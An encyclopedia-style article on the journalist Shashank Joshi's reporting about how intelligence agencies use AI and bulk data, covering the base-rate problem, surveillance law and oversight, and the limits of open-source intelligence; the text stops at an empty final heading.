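# Shashank Joshi on artificial intelligence and the work of intelligence agencies

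## Joshi's career and his writing on spying and AI

Shashank Joshi is a journalist who has written for The Economist, a London weekly, since 2018. He was its defence editor for most of that time and is now its Washington bureau chief. Some of his work covers intelligence agencies, such as America's Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which gather information that other governments, armed groups and criminals try to hide. These agencies collect far more data than their staff can read or listen to, so they have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), software that can match a face, translate an intercepted call or summarise a stack of reports. Joshi has written about what the agencies hope to get from data and software, and the obstacles they face.

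He writes as a reporter, drawing on officials, former officials, company staff and published papers. His own view is hard to identify because The Economist prints most articles without a byline, including those that deal most directly with AI in spying.

### From RUSI to The Economist

Before he became a journalist, Joshi was a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London. According to his profile at ICDS, an Estonian defence think-tank, he was then a senior research fellow at RUSI from 2014 to 2018 and also held a post at the Tony Blair Institute in the last two of those years. He worked mostly on subjects other than spying and AI. Lacuna's *Shashank Joshi*, a contributor note from the RUSI period, gives his focus as South Asia and the Middle East and lists two studies of Iran's nuclear programme, from 2012 and 2014.

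Joshi occasionally wrote about spies. In *India's intelligence agencies need fresh scrutiny* (2014), for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, he surveyed recent writing on India's foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, and its domestic one, the Intelligence Bureau. He noted that neither had a basis in statute, so parliament and the public had little oversight of them. The Intelligence Bureau was also short of more than 8,000 staff and could train 600 or 700 a year, so filling the gap would take over a decade even if nobody left. The Research and Analysis Wing was 30% short of cryptanalysts, who break codes. Joshi took these figures from the Indian journalist Praveen Swami, and remarked that Britain's electronic spy agency, GCHQ, also struggled to compete with private employers for technical staff.

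The 2014 article does not mention AI. It does discuss pay and law, and both come up again a decade later in Engelsberg Ideas' *How private intelligence companies became the new spymasters*, the one long text on modern intelligence that bears Joshi's name. The 2014 article also relays a complaint by another Indian journalist, Praveen Donthi, that reporters who grow close to intelligence officers end up printing unreliable claims from a few unnamed sources. Any writer on this subject runs that risk, including Joshi. His later essay relies at important points on "a former British intelligence officer" and an unnamed insider, whose accounts a reader cannot check.

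Joshi's other RUSI-era work that touches on intelligence dates from 2018, when Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned with a nerve agent. The Lowy Institute's later page on Joshi lists two articles on the case, one of which argued that the alternatives to Russian guilt were hard to believe. This work weighs evidence about a covert act and, again, has nothing to do with AI. His writing on spying and technology thus dates mainly from his time at The Economist. In 2020, two years after Joshi left the staff, RUSI published a substantial report on AI and national security, commissioned by GCHQ and written by Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva.

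Joshi covered defence at The Economist for nearly eight years. Roush (2026), in *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*, reported his new post on 23 April 2026, and Roush (2026), in *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor*, named Alex Turner, a British Army officer, as his successor from September. The fullest account of the years between is the biography published by RUSI, where Joshi remains a distinguished fellow. He wrote the War Room, a weekly newsletter with more than 120,000 subscribers, from 2023 to 2026. He also hosts Inside Defence, a monthly video podcast whose guests have included an MI6 chief. In 2025 the French defence ministry invited him to give the keynote speech on AI and war at the École Militaire in Paris. That speech concerned armed forces, and views on AI in combat do not automatically apply to AI in spying, where the work is mostly reading, listening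 and judging.

### How an agency works, and where AI enters

An intelligence agency works in four stages. It collects information, processes it into usable form, analyses it and reports the result to decision-makers, such as a government that wants to know whether a neighbour is about to move troops to the border.

The first step is collection. The agency might recruit an officer on the neighbour's general staff, which is human intelligence, the oldest kind. It might intercept the army's radio and telephone communications, which is signals intelligence, or sigint, a category that also covers other electronic signals. It might also buy commercial satellite pictures of the barracks or read what soldiers post online. This is open-source intelligence, which comes from material anyone may lawfully see or buy, including company records.

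AI can help here by choosing where to look and by monitoring continuously. Joshi's essay mentions administrators of criminal chat rooms who wipe one channel and open another, so a collector must either be vigilant or automate the job. AI's role in human intelligence has been slower to attract attention. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, observes that most discussion had focused on analysis, while the most advanced models were already changing the daily work of case officers, who recruit and run agents. It predicts that human intelligence will grow in importance.

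Processing turns the collected data into something a person can use. People or software must decrypt the calls, transcribe and translate them, discard the irrelevant ones and label the rest. The volume of data causes the most trouble at this stage. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* points out that automated systems online began to outnumber human users more than a decade ago, and that machines also produce data when they communicate with each other.

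It is also where AI has the longest history. America's National Security Agency (NSA) and GCHQ explored early AI to transcribe and translate the Soviet phone calls they had begun intercepting in bulk in the 1960s, as The Economist recalled in *Spy agencies have big hopes for AI* (2021). The technique took a long time to become useful, and a former European officer told the paper that his service still relied on native speakers in Afghanistan in the 2000s. Image analysis developed in a similar way. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI* contrasts Constance Babington-Smith, the wartime photo-interpreter who spotted a German V1 rocket base by eye in 1943, with present-day algorithms that scan thousands of satellite images a minute. These algorithms use machine learning, in which software learns from many examples what, say, a missile launcher looks like, without a programmer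 writing the rules.

In the third stage an analyst works out what the evidence means, such as whether the troops are preparing to attack or holding an exercise. This usually depends on comparing different kinds of evidence, here the call, the picture and the agent's report. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) starts from AI's growing capacity to process, analyse and combine large and varied sets of data. Grunspan used to direct the CIA's Digital Futures work, and Smith and VanderVeen work there. Bill Burns and Richard Moore, as heads of the CIA and MI6, described more modest uses in the Financial Times. According to TechSpot's *The CIA and MI6 are now using generative AI for modern espionage*, they wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find the important item in a large collection.

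Prediction is the most ambitious use. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, had used generative AI to forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is not enough to judge the method. We would also need to know how many other invasions it rated 80% likely, and how many of those happened.

In the last stage, reporting, the agency writes a brief account of the finding for a minister or commander and fairly states how sure it is. The obvious tool is a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that can translate, summarise, answer questions and write. A single model can therefore serve at several stages, for example by translating a call and later drafting the minister's summary. Large language models are the text-producing branch of generative AI, which also includes systems that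 make images and video. In May 2024 Fortune reported that American officials were eager for the technology but well aware that it was new and brittle. The models have improved a great deal since.

The stage at which software is used affects how easily people can catch its mistakes. An editor can compare a draft report with the evidence behind it. But if a filter at the processing stage discards the one call that mattered, or a translation program turns "exercise" into "operation", the analyst may never learn of the mistake.

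### The texts and the evidence that he wrote them

Six texts or groups of texts make up the main body of work. In order of date they are:

- March 2021: *Spy agencies have big hopes for AI*, an Economist article on what agencies wanted to automate and why software that finds patterns well still struggles to pick out a terrorist.
- 2021: an Economist cover story on the rise of open-source intelligence.
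- July 2024: a Technology Quarterly, one of The Economist's long supplements on technology, about the future of espionage. Its chapters include *Intelligence, Inc* (2024), on private firms that both compete and co-operate with spies. A leader, the paper's term for an editorial, accompanied it, as did a 41-minute podcast, The Economist's *SpookGPT* (2024), on how cameras, phones and the internet feed spies with data and make it harder for them to stay undercover.
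- 2024 or soon after: the signed essay in Engelsberg Ideas, an online magazine, on what private companies and public data can and cannot do in place of a secret service. It carries no date, but its photograph shows a Russian airfield in July 2024.
- Summer 2025: *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025), an Economist article that the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted on 2 August, on American agencies' use of large language models.
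- November 2025: a handful of posts on Bluesky, a social network, about human spying in a digital age.

The signed essay is certainly Joshi's, but it is the text that mentions AI least. The term appears once, in a remark by Jason Matheny of RAND, an American research organisation, about how hard it is to lure people from AI laboratories into government. The essay is mainly about data: who holds it, who may lawfully use it, and how secret and public material fit together. These issues determine what an agency's AI would have to work with, so the essay is indirectly relevant to AI in intelligence work.

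Joshi's authorship of the Technology Quarterly is the next most certain. RUSI's biography credits him with a special report on the future of espionage, and no other Economist publication fits that description as well. The podcast, which came out nine days after *Intelligence, Inc*, names him as a contributor alongside General Sir Jim Hockenhull of Britain's Strategic Command, whom the essay also quotes. The essay repeats interviews and arguments from the Technology Quarterly at length, which would be odd if somebody else had done the reporting. However, the biography says he "has written or co-authored" his cover stories and special reports, so a colleague may have contributed to some chapters. Neither RUSI nor King's College London credits him with the leader.

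The only evidence for Joshi's Economist cover story on open-source intelligence is a line in his profile at King's College London, where he has been a visiting fellow in the war studies department. The profile lists the rise of open-source intelligence among his recent cover stories but gives no title or date. The credit is probably accurate, because people usually write or at least check such profiles themselves, and colleagues could easily spot a false claim to an Economist cover.

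The two articles on AI itself are harder to attribute. Both appeared while Joshi was defence editor, and ICDS lists intelligence among the subjects he covered in that post. The 2021 article and the signed essay both discuss the laws that restrain Western agencies, and each quotes an unnamed former European intelligence official, but these are small resemblances because the legal point and such sources are common in reporting on intelligence. Other staff at The Economist might also write about AI. Alok Jha, its science and technology editor in 2024, hosted the espionage podcast. It is reasonable to guess that Joshi wrote or helped to write both articles, but his job title is weak evidence of authorship.

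A statement from Joshi would settle whether he wrote the articles, and he sometimes makes one. On Bluesky in November 2025, Joshi (2025) introduced an article on America's planned missile shield with the words "We wrote this week", though "we" could mean the paper as a whole. No similar remark about either AI article has come to light, so their arguments can be attributed to The Economist but only possibly to Joshi.

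On 7 November 2025 Joshi posted on Bluesky three extracts from *Smart new world*, an academic article on human intelligence in the digital age. One contained its thesis that digital technology does not remove the need for traditional agent-running, and that services should combine the two. Another described a special forces operator who received routine post at his real home address under a false name he had used abroad. The third was about Western agencies recruiting ever younger people, with a CIA internship open to 18-year-olds as its example. Joshi added no comment, so the posts show what interested him but not whether he agreed with it. The thesis is, however, consistent with his essay's argument that some secrets remain beyond the reach of public data.

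## Searching bulk data: patterns, false alarms and the law

Intelligence agencies collect phone records, travel bookings and bank transfers by the million, mostly about people who don't interest them. Officials have long hoped that AI would find the few records that matter. *Spy agencies have big hopes for AI*, a March 2021 Economist article that Joshi may have written, explained what they expected and why the newspaper was sceptical.

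### Promises and doubts in 2021

Two official documents, released within a week of each other, prompted the article. The more modest, GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, came out on 24 February 2021. It proposed software that would spot faked images and automated social-media accounts, block cyber-attacks by learning what normal network traffic looks like, and pick out suspicious chains of payments. GCHQ called its aim "augmented intelligence", in which the software would gather material from many sources and highlight the significant items, and analysts would make the decisions.

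America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went much further on 1 March. It wanted the country's 17 or so spy agencies to have a linked set of continually learning systems by 2030. These would combine everything from agents' reports to satellite images and foresee threats. The commission pointed to the Pentagon's response to covid-19 as a model, because it had merged dozens of data sets to find hotspots of infection.

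The Economist accepted the smaller claims. It noted that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a campaign group, had already used machine learning on public trade data to find unknown companies suspected of taking part in the illicit nuclear trade. It was more sceptical of the commission's plan, because laws limit what spies may do with private data and it thought the practical obstacles were just as serious.

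It argued that machine learning is good at spotting patterns, such as a distinctive use of mobile phones, but poor at predicting what one person will do. The covid comparison hides this difference. Software can find a hotspot, a district with many cases, without being right about any particular resident, but a counter-terrorism officer needs to know which resident. There are also far fewer terrorist attacks for a model to learn from than burglaries, which number in the thousands each year.

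The agencies' own drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls also lacked the labels that software needed for training. The Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, said that labelling was tedious, that people still had to do it, and that standards differed even within a single agency.

GCHQ had already conceded much of this. In its paper, it reported that most specialists urged great caution about using AI to analyse individual behaviour, and admitted that AI struggles where the past is a poor guide to the future. The article's criticism therefore applied mainly to the American commission.

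### The base-rate problem

The article's most durable argument is that even a low false-positive rate will swamp investigators if the base rate is lower still. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait an agency is looking for. A false positive is an innocent person or harmless event that a system flags as suspicious. Doctors face the same difficulty when they screen whole populations for rare diseases. The article gave no figures, so those below are invented.

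Suppose a system examines N people. Let b be the base rate, s the detection rate (the share of real targets that the system flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of innocent people that it flags). The system correctly flags sbN targets and wrongly flags f(1−b)N innocents. To find the chance that a flagged person is a real target, divide the correct flags by all the flags. N cancels out, which leaves:

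sb / (sb + f(1−b))

In a country of 60 million people with 3,000 targets, a very good system that flags 99% of targets (s) and 0.1% of innocent people (f) would catch 2,970 targets. It would also flag about 60,000 innocent people, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. If an officer needed one day to clear each innocent person, clearing them all would take about 270 working years.

If informants, tips and earlier investigations have produced a pool of 10,000 people, of whom 500 are targets, the same system flags 495 targets and nine or ten innocent people. About 98% of its flags are then right. This share is higher because the base rate has risen from one in 20,000 to one in 20, not because the software has improved. The table adds a different false-positive rate for each group.

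| Population searched | False-positive rate | Targets flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million people, 3,000 targets | 0.1% | 2,970 | about 60,000 | 4.7% |
| 60 million people, 3,000 targets | 0.005% | 2,970 | about 3,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 people, 500 targets | 0.1% | 495 | about 10 | 98% |
| 10,000 people, 500 targets | 5% | 495 | 475 | 51% |

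For even half its flags to be right across the whole country, the system must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 20,000, which is roughly the base rate. Detecting more of the targets hardly helps, because even if the system caught all 3,000 at the original false-positive rate, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

The 98% figure for the pool is probably too high. Its innocent members may be friends, relatives or customers of real suspects, so they will look more suspicious than the average citizen and trigger more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about half the flags would be wrong. Still, an agency could check 475 wrongly flagged people far more easily than 60,000.

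Software is thus much better suited to sorting leads than to screening everyone, but sorting leads cannot find anyone outside the pool. If the 500 targets are among the country's 3,000, the other 2,500 remain unknown, which is why screening still appeals. Its defenders could propose a second test for everyone the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about 2,940 targets and only 60 innocent people. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related. An aid worker who travels to Syria and phones people there, for example, may be flagged by both tests for the same innocent reason.

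### What has changed since 2021

The formula holds for any technology. Better models can raise s and lower f, but they cannot change how rare terrorists are. The article's other objections, about labels and prediction, depended at least partly on the software and data of the time.

Labelling has become less of an obstacle, at least for text. In what GCHQ's paper called supervised machine learning, an expert first tags each example with the right answer, such as "diseased" or "healthy" for a scan of a retina. With a large language model, an analyst can ask questions about raw messages without tagging them first. According to Just Security's July 2026 article *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a model asked who is organising a protest can point to someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

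That example illustrates what the models can do, but it does not come from an agency's files. Official evidence is thinner. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, summarised a classified review of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, which he oversees as inspector-general. The agencies used AI for jobs such as triaging large, complex or unstructured data for people to analyse, and neither relied on its output to make decisions. In Britain, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a lecture in May 2026 that her agency was using the newest AI to find "needles in haystacks faster than ever before". The full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). Neither Horsley nor Keast-Butler gave error rates or said whether drone video and satellite images had become as easy to search as text.

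Prediction is harder. GCHQ complained in its 2021 paper that AI ignored context and human psychology. Today's models handle context, slang and allusion far better, but they still have few examples of terrorists to learn from. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, the study GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) judged it "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI that predicts individual behaviour. Attackers' backgrounds and motives varied so widely that researchers had found no consistent profile. They also cited a large collaborative project that tried to predict how people's lives would turn out. Even with rich data, the best methods only slightly outperformed a simple benchmark, so scarce data cannot be the whole problem.

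The RUSI study predates today's models, so its verdict on feasibility should be tested again. Just Security's article explains why that would be difficult. If a system flags a man who never attacks anyone, it may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. If it misses a man who later attacks, his behaviour may have been impossible to foresee. An agency therefore cannot reliably measure s and f for such predictions. It can measure them more reliably for questions about the present, such as whether two phones belong to the same person, because investigators can often check the answer.

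The data have also changed, mainly because of encryption. The Economist's *Signals intelligence has become a cyber-activity* (2024), a chapter of its Technology Quarterly on espionage, describes what changed after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed how much of the world's communications America and its allies were collecting. A decade later, most internet traffic was encrypted and data had pooled in new places such as the cloud. Joshi's signed essay in Engelsberg Ideas adds that Apple, Google and Meta drove the shift to encryption despite opposition from police forces.

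Joshi describes most web browsing and personal messaging as end-to-end encrypted, which is too broad. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, whereas a website can normally read what its visitors send. Spies may still obtain that data from the website's servers, by legal order or hacking. Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official at the time of Snowden's disclosures, recalled that agencies lost access to some data but could still get "lots". In 2021 signals intelligence provided most of America's evidence that Russia planned to invade Ukraine.

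Encryption often hides what people say but not whom they contact or when, so it leads agencies to search bulk data for patterns, which software handles well. But a pattern of calls is usually weaker evidence of intent than the words spoken, so an agency that relies on patterns should expect more false alarms.

### The law on bulk personal data

Joshi's essay explains the British rules on bulk personal data, meaning large sets of records about people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency that holds them. The agencies may collect such data, but they need a warrant to keep or examine it. They must also show that getting, keeping and using the data is proportionate to a specific aim, so believing that it might be useful one day is not enough.

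British courts have a four-part test of proportionality, which Babuta and colleagues set out. A measure passes if its aim is important enough to limit a basic right, it serves that aim, no less intrusive measure would do, and it strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The base rate matters here too, because a search that flags 20 innocent people for every target is harder to justify than one that flags hardly any.

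Rules of this kind can prevent useful intelligence work. Joshi cites a former European intelligence official who thought the law in some European countries would now rule out VENONA, a long Allied effort to collect and decrypt Soviet wartime messages. VENONA eventually exposed a number of Soviet agents, and it is a good example because nobody could have known in advance whom the messages would expose. The essay does not name the countries, so it is unclear whether Britain is one of them.

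Britain has since relaxed its rules, which the essay does not mention. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, backed a lighter regime for data sets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament created one in 2024. Biometric Update reported objections from 26 rights groups that the bill weakened safeguards. Joshi's description of the warrant therefore fits the more sensitive data sets best.

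American law gives special protection to Americans' records. Joshi quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, as saying that it is "hard or impossible" to find and remove those records from a large data set. She concludes that the agencies have fallen far behind private firms, which face no such rule.

Just Security's article starts from a similar difficulty but focuses on the risk to people whose data is collected. Foreign surveillance sweeps up Americans' messages, and the agencies have rules for handling them. With some exceptions, they must delete the material after five years and mask Americans' names in reports. Section 702, the best-known surveillance law, also requires them to record any search for a particular American. The article argues that language models weaken all these protections. A model could generate reasons to keep material faster than officials could check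 them, work out a masked name from its context, or lead an analyst to an American nobody had searched for by name. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, though the programme was still running under earlier court approvals when the article appeared. Harding and Just Security could both be right, since a rule can slow an agency down and still give people little protection.

Private intelligence firms have more freedom to buy and combine personal data, although they are not allowed to hack networks or break into buildings. China's spies have more freedom still. Joshi notes that Chinese hackers stole more than 22 million American security-clearance records in 2015 and the credit records of 148 million Americans in 2017. He quotes Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, who says the Chinese method of gathering the broadest possible data and then filtering it dates back to the 1930s.

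The base-rate problem affects China too, but less severely in these cases. A file of security clearances is a preselected pool of people with access to secrets. A state that cares little about innocent suspects can also tolerate more false alarms. The thefts show how much data China has obtained, but the essay offers no evidence that Chinese analysts use it better than Western ones would.

### Oversight and secrecy

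The Economist argued in a July 2024 leader, *How spies should use technology*, that states which forbid such collection blind themselves, but that collection without legal authority and oversight invites a backlash. Events after Snowden's disclosures support the warning, as there was a fierce public debate and the spread of encryption made intercepted messages harder to read.

In Britain, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve an interception warrant, according to GCHQ's 2021 paper. A parliamentary committee, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, a complaints tribunal and the data-protection regulator also oversee GCHQ. The agency assesses the effect on privacy when it trains software on operational data and again when it uses the software, and the commissioner's office can audit those assessments.

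Babuta and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the process for authorising surveillance concentrates on collection, even though a new analytical tool can make data that an agency already holds far more revealing. Computer Weekly made a similar case for oversight in its report on a 2025 panel chaired by Brian Leveson, the investigatory powers commissioner, because AI could let investigations cover many more people.

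*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London-based rights group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, argued that the safeguards had fallen behind. It found that the agencies can be exempt from parts of data-protection, human-rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance statute, leaves serious gaps on AI. The group wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. Its shorter article, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, likens agencies' use of data to predict threats, instead of investigating known ones, to a move from spearfishing to trawling. That would mean screening everyone, which produces the most false alarms, instead of sorting leads.

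The evidence for this change is indirect. Nobody can use Britain's freedom-of-information law to get documents from the agencies, so Privacy International relied on official statements, leaks and procurement notices, and extrapolated from police forces and foreign agencies. Its legal criticisms are easier to check because the statutes are public. Horsley, who could see classified material, found a more cautious use of AI, but looked only at New Zealand.

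The British government is not known to have replied. The closest thing to a reply is Keast-Butler's lecture, given more than five months before the report. According to the text published by ThePrint, she said that everything GCHQ does is "legal, responsible and proportionate". That does not answer Privacy International's main complaint, which is about what the law allows.

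## Open and secret sources: what public data can replace

Laws restrict what spies may do with private records, but anyone can study satellite pictures, company filings and social media. In his signed essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Joshi argues that this open-source intelligence can answer many, but not all, of the questions that once required spies, and that it is often most useful when an agency combines it with secrets. *Intelligence, Inc*, from The Economist's 2024 Technology Quarterly, contains a shorter version of the same argument.

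The Economist had been more enthusiastic in August 2021, when it ran a cover story on the subject. The accompanying leader, *The promise of open-source intelligence*, welcomed a trend that made it harder for governments to lie. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, had used a few photographs, satellite images and elementary geometry to show Russia's role in shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014. The leader admitted that amateurs make mistakes. Internet users studying the scene of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing picked out several suspects, all innocent. The newspaper expected rival researchers to correct such errors, though a correction may come too late for someone falsely accused.

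Joshi presented an episode of The Economist's podcast *Babbage* (2021) on the same subject three days after the issue's date. The only other evidence that he wrote the cover story is his King's College profile.

### What companies and amateurs have found

The first case in Joshi's essay is an attack on India's power grid. Hackers often use hijacked devices to relay instructions to malware they have planted in a network. Recorded Future, an American company, scans the whole internet for such relays. Its analysts noticed security cameras in Taiwan and South Korea exchanging data with the Indian grid for no apparent reason, and concluded that Chinese spies were using the cameras to reach their malware.

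In *Continued Targeting of Indian Power Grid Assets by Chinese State-Sponsored Activity Group* (April 2022), Recorded Future reported likely intrusions at seven or more of the centres that control electricity supply in Indian states, all in the north, near the disputed border with China. The centres held little worth stealing, so the company thought the hackers were probably studying the grid or preparing for a later operation.

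Joshi writes that no Indian agency or close ally foiled the attack. *Targeting of the Indian power grid* (2022), an entry in a database run by CFR, an American think-tank, reports that India claimed to have foiled it and that China denied involvement. Outsiders cannot tell whether Indian spies already knew about the intrusion, but the case shows that a private company could find it without a state's powers.

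The missile silos in Gansu, in north-western China, took less equipment to find. Decker Eveleth, a student, had heard rumours of new launch sites and reasoned that China would put them on flat land, far from American radars in Japan and South Korea. He searched satellite pictures of Inner Mongolia without success, then found 120 silos under construction in neighbouring Gansu. Another researcher found a second field in Xinjiang a month later, as The Economist reported in *Trainspotting, but with nukes* (2021). Joshi's essay dates the rumours to August 2021, which is slightly too late, since *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, 2021) places even the second discovery in the last week of July.

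American agencies may have spotted the silos first and kept quiet. In the same article, The Economist recalled a precedent from 1960, when John Kennedy accused the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower had satellite evidence that the Soviets had only a handful, but could not mention it without revealing what his satellites could see. Commercial pictures avoid this problem because a government can buy and publish them without exposing a secret source.

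Microsoft tracks 78 trillion "signals" a day, or about 900 million a second, according to Joshi's essay. A signal can be as slight as a phone connecting to a cloud server. Joshi concludes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are, in one sense, the largest signals-intelligence agencies on the planet. But the count measures only volume, and a record of a connection is usually worth much less than an intercepted order. The data are also private, since outsiders cannot inspect the traffic on Microsoft's network. They show that companies can rival spy agencies, but they don't show that public data can.

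For the state's side of the comparison, Joshi relies on General Sir Jim Hockenhull, who ran Britain's Defence Intelligence until May 2022. In *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, a speech published that December, Hockenhull said open sources contributed "perhaps" about 20% of Defence Intelligence's current processes, and that he wanted to invert the ratio. Joshi's essay leaves out the "perhaps". The figure was a rough estimate, and it measures open sources' share of processes rather than of useful findings.

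Hockenhull said open sources had been strong on what was happening in Ukraine, where and when, but unreliable on why and on what would come next. He wanted public material to supply most of the context and secret intelligence to help with the harder questions.

### The "existential challenge" and the warning about Ukraine

Lucy Mason, a former defence official, and Jason M, a serving intelligence official who withheld his surname, wanted a bigger change. In *Emerging from the Shadows*, a paper for the Alan Turing Institute in London, Mason and M (2023) argued that British intelligence faced "an existential challenge" from data companies and open-source providers that were out-competing it. They proposed replacing a closed, centralised community with an open network that would serve all parts of government.

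Joshi treats this as a call to start again from scratch, which he says is "probably going too far". He points to secrets that only states had before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, such as intercepts of Russia's war plans and signs that it was moving blood plasma to the front in mid-January. An army on exercise has little need for large stocks of plasma, so their movement suggested that commanders expected casualties.

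In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, open sources exposed a misleading official statement but could not show whether Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. *A new era of transparent warfare beckons* (The Economist, 2022), published five days before the invasion, followed a set of Russian vehicles from a camp at Rechitsa, in Belarus. A commercial satellite photographed them there in neat rows on 4 February. By 14 February most had gone, and Russia's defence ministry was announcing a withdrawal. But a TikTok video showed an armoured convoy farther south, closer to Ukraine, and an analyst matched an emblem on one vehicle to a brigade that had been at Rechitsa.

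Secret sources came much closer. Hockenhull told The Record in an interview published in 2026, *Britain’s next war won’t be an away game*, that Britain had known Russia planned to take Kyiv in five to seven days and finish most of the operation in about 35 days. A week before the invasion, Britain published a map of the routes Russian forces would take.

Even so, the agencies misjudged the war. The intercepts revealed Russia's plan but could not show how well it would work. The CIA and MI6 assumed that Russia would win quickly, while other European services refused to believe the invasion was coming, according to a Guardian investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026). Hockenhull said his staff had listed Russia's weaknesses but had not imagined that all of them would matter at the same time. They also knew little about how Ukraine meant to fight.

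Joshi names three more secrets that only states had uncovered: Russia's development of an orbital nuclear weapon, Iran's supply of ballistic missiles to Russia, and Iranian computer modelling relevant to nuclear weapons. Readers have to take these largely on trust, whereas the invasion confirmed the warning about Ukraine.

Joshi's examples are a good answer to anyone who would abolish secret intelligence, but Mason and M wanted to keep "a core of security intelligence" and build up open sources around it, so their dispute with him is mainly about how to organise the rest. Ardi Janjeva, Alexander Harris and Joe Byrne proposed a milder plan in a 2022 paper described on RUSI's *Open-Source Intelligence* page. They found the government's open-source work fragmented and wanted to make it a "core" intelligence discipline.

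### Joining public data to secrets

Any of these reforms would run into what Joshi considers the second limit on open sources. Public data are often most revealing when an agency combines them with its own secrets, a form of data fusion. But officials keep unclassified computer networks, which they call the low side, apart from classified ones, the high side, and moving a question or a data set in either direction causes trouble.

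Suppose an agency is tracking a phone that it thinks belongs to a Russian intelligence officer, but it does not know what name the officer travels under. The phone was in Vienna from 3 to 5 March and in Lisbon from 19 to 21 April. A company sells access to a database of hotel bookings, and the guests who stayed in both cities on those dates would make a short list of suspects. The phone's movements are on the high side (classified systems), while the bookings are on the low side (unclassified systems).

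The quick way is to send the question down to an unclassified computer, where an analyst types the cities and dates into the company's website and gets, say, four names. The company's server records the search, the account that made it and the names it returned. An unnamed person familiar with such work told Joshi, "What's actually sensitive is the question you ask." If Russian spies have hacked the server or recruited an employee, they can recognise their colleague's trips. They will know that someone is looking for him and may guess that his phone gave him away.

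The other way is for the agency to buy the whole database, copy it to its classified network and search it there. The company learns that it has a big customer, but not which guest the agency is interested in. But to answer one question, the agency must store millions of irrelevant bookings and constantly buy new ones. The next question may need shipping records or a leaked visa file. In Britain, keeping such records may also require a warrant. Joshi reports that cloud computing secure enough for highly classified data is too scarce for this, except in the very wealthiest countries.

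Joshi does not discuss one possible compromise. The agency could request every booking in Vienna in March and in Lisbon in April, then look for matches on its classified network. The request would reveal two cities and two months instead of a particular pair of trips, and the agency would have to move only part of the database. A wider request would hide more but require moving more data. Small files are easier to handle because an agency can copy them whole, so the problem is worst with data sets that are huge, change daily and stay on a company's own servers.

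Joshi doesn't say in either text how much secure computing costs, and his main source is anonymous, so it is hard to tell how often cost is the real obstacle. The insider also complained of agencies unwilling to "engage with the world of data", a problem that more computers would not solve.

### Where AI comes in

Most of this argument concerns access to data. Only Jason Matheny mentions AI by name, in a remark about recruitment. Someone leaving an AI laboratory might have to wait a year for security clearance, and lower pay is another deterrent. Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, adds that his staff can rarely work from home and cannot bring their phones to the office. An agency that cannot hire people from AI laboratories may have to buy their work from companies.

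Automation matters more to the essay than the single mention suggests. Recorded Future collects millions of images a day and extracts any visible text to look for patterns. It found the Indian intrusions by combining automated analysis of network traffic with expert judgment. The 2021 cover story described researchers feeding satellite images to machine-learning software to find patterns that people would miss. But Eveleth found his silos, the best-known discovery of that summer, by reasoning and looking, with little use of AI.

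In his only sentence on face recognition, Joshi writes that Israel's armed forces and signals-intelligence units used private firms' tools, including Google Photos, to help identify Palestinians in Gaza. He offers this as an example of how companies expand what a state can collect. He does not mention false matches, which could have grave consequences for people misidentified in a war.

*Intelligence, Inc* gives the clearest example of AI use, which the signed essay omits. Primer, a San Francisco company, gave a government eight hours' warning of a cyber-threat by finding hackers' boasts on the deep web, which search engines do not index. Its software analysed large amounts of text alongside the client's own data, so this is also a case of fusion. The Washington Times (2024) likewise reported that a Primer product could process both public and classified material.

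Eight hours could be enough to disconnect a vulnerable system. But the chapter does not name the government or the target, or report whether the warning prevented any damage. Hackers also boast about attacks that never happen, so one success is not enough to judge the software. The same was true of Rhombus Power's forecast of the invasion.

Automated collection can also make deception more rewarding, because software that gathers every video will also gather staged ones. The Economist warned in 2022 that an army could drive tanks the wrong way to mislead people watching TikTok. *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India’s Security Strategy* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think-tank, treats the use of open sources for deception and counter-espionage as a growing threat.

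### Human spies under constant surveillance

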